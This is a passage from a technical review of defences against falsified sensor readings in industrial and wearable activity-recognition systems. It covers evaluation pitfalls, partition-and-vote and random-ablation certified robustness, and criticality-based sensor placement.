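Xu and Li selected 74 studies from 328 search results and found recurring weaknesses. Researchers often tune and test a detector on the same kind of attack, so it may learn patterns specific to one attack program. Some choose the threshold after seeing the test results. Others split recordings at random, which can put nearly identical windows in both the training and test data. Studies also seldom measure energy use, maintenance costs or the effects of long-term drift.

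Other researchers have measured how much such choices matter. Alemayehu and colleagues found that 99.8% of the test records in one public dataset also appeared in the training data. Lenz and colleagues compared ways of grouping plant readings into categories and found that the best one depended on the score used. One grouping had an accuracy of 0.77 and a recall of 0.00, so it was usually right only because most of the data were normal.

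Realistic attack data are also scarce. *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) found that detectors trained on attacks need many examples, which a working plant can rarely record. Detectors trained only on normal data don't need these examples for training, but they are hard to tune without attacks to test them on. Wolsing and colleagues think these problems may help explain why plants use so few intrusion detectors of either kind.

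Showing that false alarms are rare takes a lot of clean data. If a detector raises none in N independent windows, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. To support a rate of one in 10,000, the wearable system would need 30,000 separate windows without a false alarm, or 83 hours of recordings. The two people in Kurniawan and colleagues' test provided little more than 20 minutes of recordings between them, enough for about 130 separate windows. That is too little to show whether stricter thresholds would make the method usable all day.

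A credible test of sensor identification should therefore report:

- what the attacker knows and can change, with results for an attacker who targets the detector and tries to frame an honest sensor
- how the researchers chose the thresholds and risk groups before the test
- false alarms per day on long recordings from new people, sites and dates, including worn, faulty and missing sensors
- recall and precision of identification, by sensor and by device, with false alarms on clean data included for several plausible attack rates
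- results when the attacker controls two groups, or sensors that match no group on the list
- how often the method mistakes a fault for an attack, or an attack for a fault
- the time from the first false reading to a named sensor, on the hardware that would run the detector
- what the system does with a flagged sensor, and how much harm the attack still causes

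## What can a system do without knowing which sensor was attacked?

A false alarm about the wrist device does little harm if the system can give the right answer without acting on the alarm. Some defences aim for this by limiting how much any small set of sensors can affect the output, so that the system can tolerate an attack on one device without determining which one was attacked.

### One vote per group of sensors

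In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) describe a method called feature partition aggregation. (An ℓ₀ attack may change only a limited number of inputs, but may change those by any amount.) The method has three steps:

1. Divide the inputs into groups that do not overlap.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Give each model one vote and output the answer with the most votes.

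False readings in one group reach only one model, so they can change only one vote. Suppose seven models vote 5 to 2 for "sitting" over "cycling". An attacker who corrupts one group can switch one vote from sitting to cycling, which leaves 4 to 3. Corrupting two groups can make it 3 to 4, and the system then outputs "cycling".

Each changed vote reduces the lead by two, so the number of attacked groups that the answer can withstand is

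r = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

If a tie would go to the runner-up, the lead counts as one vote smaller. A vote of 5 to 2 gives r = 1 either way.

The operator sees the votes only after any attack, but can apply the same arithmetic in reverse. If the operator sees a 5 to 2 vote and at most one group is false, the true readings would have given the same answer by at least 4 to 3. This shows that the attack did not change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong because the models can make mistakes on true readings.

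The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every model and can send any reading. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, averaging three models' scores failed because one extreme score could outweigh two moderate ones, but here no model has more than one vote. The guarantee also covers tampering with the training data. An attacker who already controlled a sensor when the operator collected that data could have falsified its readings in every example, but only one model would have learned from them. Earlier certified defences against ℓ₀ attacks do not cover this danger, which Hammoudeh and Lowd illustrate with a sensor network.

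To protect against the takeover of a device, the groups of inputs assigned to the models have to match the risk groups. Hammoudeh and Lowd often assign inputs at random, which gives each model a similar amount of information. In the wearable system, random assignment could spread the ankle's nine channels over several models, so an intruder who took over that device could change several votes. Each device would therefore need its own model. With three models, only a unanimous vote can withstand an attack on one device, which matches the 2s + 1 rule for thermometers. But many votes would not be unanimous, because the chest model cannot distinguish standing from sitting. An attack on all three accelerometers would reach every model, so the guarantee would not apply.

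### What the guarantee costs

Models that each see only part of the data make more mistakes. Hammoudeh and Lowd measured this on the Weather dataset, where the task is to predict the temperature to within 3 °C from 128 inputs, such as date and location. The system outputs the median of the models' predictions, which allows a similar guarantee. In the last column, a wrong prediction counts as withstanding no attack.

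| Models | Correct predictions | False inputs withstood (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 0 |
| 5 | 85.3% | 2 |
| 11 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 21 | 76.1% | 4 |
| 31 | 67.1% | 3 |
| 51 | 55.3% | 1 |

With more than 21 models, both accuracy and robustness fall because each model has so little information that it often votes wrongly, and every wrong vote cancels a right one. Dividing the inputs also loses the relationships between them. In the wearable system, for example, no model could compare data from the wrist with data from the ankle.

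With five models, 85.3% of predictions were correct, 77.4% were certain to stay correct if an attacker falsified any one input, and 62.7% were certain to stay correct if the attacker falsified any two. These inputs are not separate physical sensors, so the loss in accuracy could be larger or smaller in a real sensor network.

When there are more than two possible answers, a second round of voting can help. Every model, even one that first voted for another answer, chooses between the two leading answers. On small photographs, this raised the median number of altered pixels the system could withstand from 11 to 13. The system with the second round used 115 models and was right 62% of the time, compared with 95% for a single model.

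### Leaving out random parts of the input

Another approach runs one model many times on random fragments of the input and takes a majority vote. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) adapts this to multimodal models by sampling each modality separately. The paper tests the method on RAVDESS, a set of recordings for recognising emotions from video and sound. Each run keeps 5 of a recording's 108 image frames and 1,000 of its 79,380 audio frames.

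The guarantee depends on q, the share of possible fragments that contain no altered frames. An attack can change the model's answer only on the other fragments, a share of 1 − q. In the worst case, all of these switch from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2(1 − q). The leading answer is therefore safe if its original lead is at least that large.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues tested randomised ablation, an older method that samples 3,000 frames from the combined list of image and audio frames. The table shows the calculated values of q and the required lead, and the share of recordings for which each method guaranteed a correct answer.

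| Method | Frames altered in each modality | q | Lead required | Guaranteed correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMCert | 8 | 0.61 | 0.78 | over 40% |
| MMCert | 10 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0% |
| Randomised ablation | 8 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0% |

The older method does worse because it keeps about 3.8% of the audio frames instead of 1.3%, so its fragments are more likely to include altered audio. But both zeros are also partly due to the small number of fragments tested. Wang and colleagues estimated the lead from 100 fragments at 99.9% confidence, and even a unanimous vote among 100 fragments can't establish a lead above 0.9 at that confidence. With more fragments, both methods might guarantee some answers.

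MMCert suits attacks that alter a small part of each modality. Its guarantee disappears when an attacker takes over a whole sensor. If every audio frame is false, for example, every fragment contains false audio. Wang and colleagues advise keeping fewer elements from the modality that is easier to attack, as long as this does not reduce accuracy on clean data.

The same calculation would work if each element were a whole sensor. With 20 sensors and three kept in each run, 85% of fragments would exclude a single attacked sensor, so the answer would need a lead of 0.30. With two attacked sensors, the required lead would be 0.57. The model would have to work with any three sensors. Wang and colleagues did not test this approach.

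### Guarantees published since MMCert

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers an attacker who replaces some words in a text and also makes small changes to an accompanying image. It proves that separate guarantees for the text and the image do not combine into a guarantee for both, because each change can be within its own safe limit while the two together change the answer.

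They also tested random removal in the style of MMCert on memes whose text and image are harmless separately but hateful together. The method could not guarantee the right answer for any of these memes, because the fragments it kept lost the combination that made the meme hateful. The same problem could arise when sensors supply different parts of the evidence. Delattre and colleagues also describe COMMIT, a 2025 method for systems with several sensors, but its guarantee covers geometric transformations such as rotations, not arbitrary false readings.

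*SAGG* (2026) gives a simple formula for attacks on one modality, provided the model processes each modality separately and then combines them linearly:

largest safe change = lead / 2L

The lead is the gap between the two highest scores, and L is an upper limit on how much any score can move per unit of change in that modality. If the lead is 2 and L is 4, changes of up to 0.25 units cannot alter the answer. An attacker who has broken into the ankle device can make much larger changes.

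These guarantees do not yet extend to the largest models. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that certifying a whole multimodal system remains difficult, although researchers have certified some parts. Training a fusion model against attacks on one input can also make it less robust to attacks on others, according to research described in *Safety in Embodied AI*. A defender who guesses the wrong sensor may therefore make the model more vulnerable. The proposed remedy is to train against attacks on all inputs.

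### Finding where another sensor is needed

All these defences need the remaining sensors to contain enough information. Kurniawan and colleagues measure this with a quantity called criticality, which shows how much a system depends on one risk group to tell two activities apart. To calculate it, they run the feature-removable model (FRM) without that group on clean data:

C_g(i, j) = average score for activity j, without group g, on data from activity i

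For example, if the person is walking and three windows recorded without the ankle device score 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 for climbing stairs, the criticality is 0.9. Criticality is near 0 when the data from the other devices is enough to rule out the wrong activity, and near 1 when it isn't.

The wearable system has 396 combinations of device, true activity and wrong activity. Only nine have a criticality above 0.5, and four are above 0.9:

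| Device left out | True activity | Wrong activity | Criticality | With the activities reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle | Walking | Climbing stairs | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| Wrist | Sitting | Standing | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Wrist | Sitting | Raising arms | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Wrist | Raising arms | Standing | 0.99 | 0.24 |

The published table may contain a copying error, because its rows for standing and sitting are identical for the ankle and the chest. This does not affect the four values above.

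Kurniawan and colleagues propose a design procedure based on criticality:

1. Build the system with the existing sensors and train an FRM.
2. Decide which activities the system must be able to tell apart.
3. List the sensors that an attacker might compromise together.
4. Calculate the criticality of each group for the important pairs.
5. If any value is too high, add a sensor and repeat the assessment.

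According to the first row of the table, the system needs a sensor outside the ankle device that can distinguish walking from climbing. An air-pressure sensor on the chest might work, because pressure falls as a person climbs. Adding it to the ankle device would not help, because the system would have to ignore it along with the device's other sensors. For the wrist, a device on the other arm might show whether the arms are raised. But if both wrist devices run the same vulnerable software, they form one risk group, and the second adds no protection against that flaw. Kurniawan and colleagues have not tested the procedure by adding a sensor.

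Criticality also shows where identification is likely to fail, since the FRM can miss an attack if the false activity still scores highly without the attacked device. But criticality is an average, so a value of 0.14 could mean that every window scores 0.14, or that one window in seven scores close to 1 and the rest score close to 0. An attacker who can choose when to attack would wait for a high-scoring window, so a designer should also check the highest scores.

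### How well the activity recogniser works without one device

Kurniawan and colleagues also measured how accurately the FRM recognises activities without one of the devices. They counted every activity that scored above 0.60 as part of the FRM's answer.

| Device left out | Average precision | Average recall | Activity with the lowest precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle | 0.97 | 0.99 | Climbing stairs, 0.71 |
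| Wrist | 0.97 | 0.99 | Sitting, 0.76 |
| Chest | 0.99 | 0.99 | Knee-bending, 0.75 |

The original recogniser averaged 0.98 on both measures with all three devices, so losing one makes little difference for most activities. Recall stays high partly because the FRM can output several activities at once. Without the ankle device, it may return "walking or climbing stairs", which is enough for detecting whether someone is moving but not for counting stairs.

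The chest row gives 0.99, but the 12 precision values behind it average 0.97. The 0.75 for knee-bending may be a misprint, since changing it to 0.99 would bring the average to 0.99. The criticality results support this, since they show almost no confusion with knee-bending when the chest device is missing.

The wrist results are also hard to reconcile. Criticality suggests that the FRM often mistakes sitting and arm-raising for standing without the wrist device, yet the precision for standing is 1.00. This may again be because the models were trained separately, so a designer could train several FRMs and use the highest criticality from any of them.

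These figures also assume that the system excludes the attacked device. If it keeps that device, the false readings still affect the answer, and if it flags all three, it has no data left.

### What identification adds

The defences make different assumptions and offer different kinds of protection:

| Defence | Main assumption | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out groups to find the attacked one | The remaining sensors rule out the false activity | Usually names the device, but may miss it or flag others |
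| Partition and vote | The attacker controls no more than r groups | The attack cannot change the answer |
| Random removal | The attacker alters a limited number of elements in each modality | The attack cannot change the answer, with a small chance that the guarantee is wrong |
| Adding sensors where criticality is high | The list of risks is right and the clean data are typical | No guarantee, but makes the system less dependent on any one group |

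The FRM could also protect the output without naming a device. The system would accept an activity only if it scored highly in every run that left out one device. If the attacker controls only one device, one of those runs contains no false readings. In the earlier example, where the person is sitting but the attacker makes the recogniser output "cycling", cycling scored only 0.03 without the ankle device, and sitting scored only 0.11 without the chest device. Neither activity scores highly in all three runs, so the system would give no answer. This avoids the false answer, but an operator would need to know that the ankle readings are false to rely on the run without them and conclude that the person is sitting. Similarly, the drones tested by Dash and colleagues usually flew better when they ignored only the attacked sensors than when they ignored all their sensors. Learned fusion, such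 as the odd-one-out network, falls between these options because it reduces the weight of a suspect input without removing it.

An operator who doesn't know which sensor was attacked also cannot repair it, so the attacker keeps control of it. In the example with seven models, the first attacked group reduced the vote from 5–2 to 4–3. If the attacker takes over a second group months later, the vote can become 3–4. A fault in an unattacked group could have the same effect. Finding and repairing the first sensor would restore the 5–2 margin.

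The operator could use the vote for the output while running an identification method to find the attacked group. A model that disagrees with the majority for days is a reasonable suspect, though it may just have less informative sensors. If the operator correctly removes the attacked model when the vote is 4–3, the vote becomes 4–2, and a second attacked group could at most force a tie.

If the operator removes an honest model that voted with the majority, a 4–3 majority becomes a 3–3 tie. An attacker who can frame an honest device could therefore gain from automatic removal. Keeping every vote until a technician has inspected the suspect device is safer, provided the remaining lead is large enough to withstand the attack.
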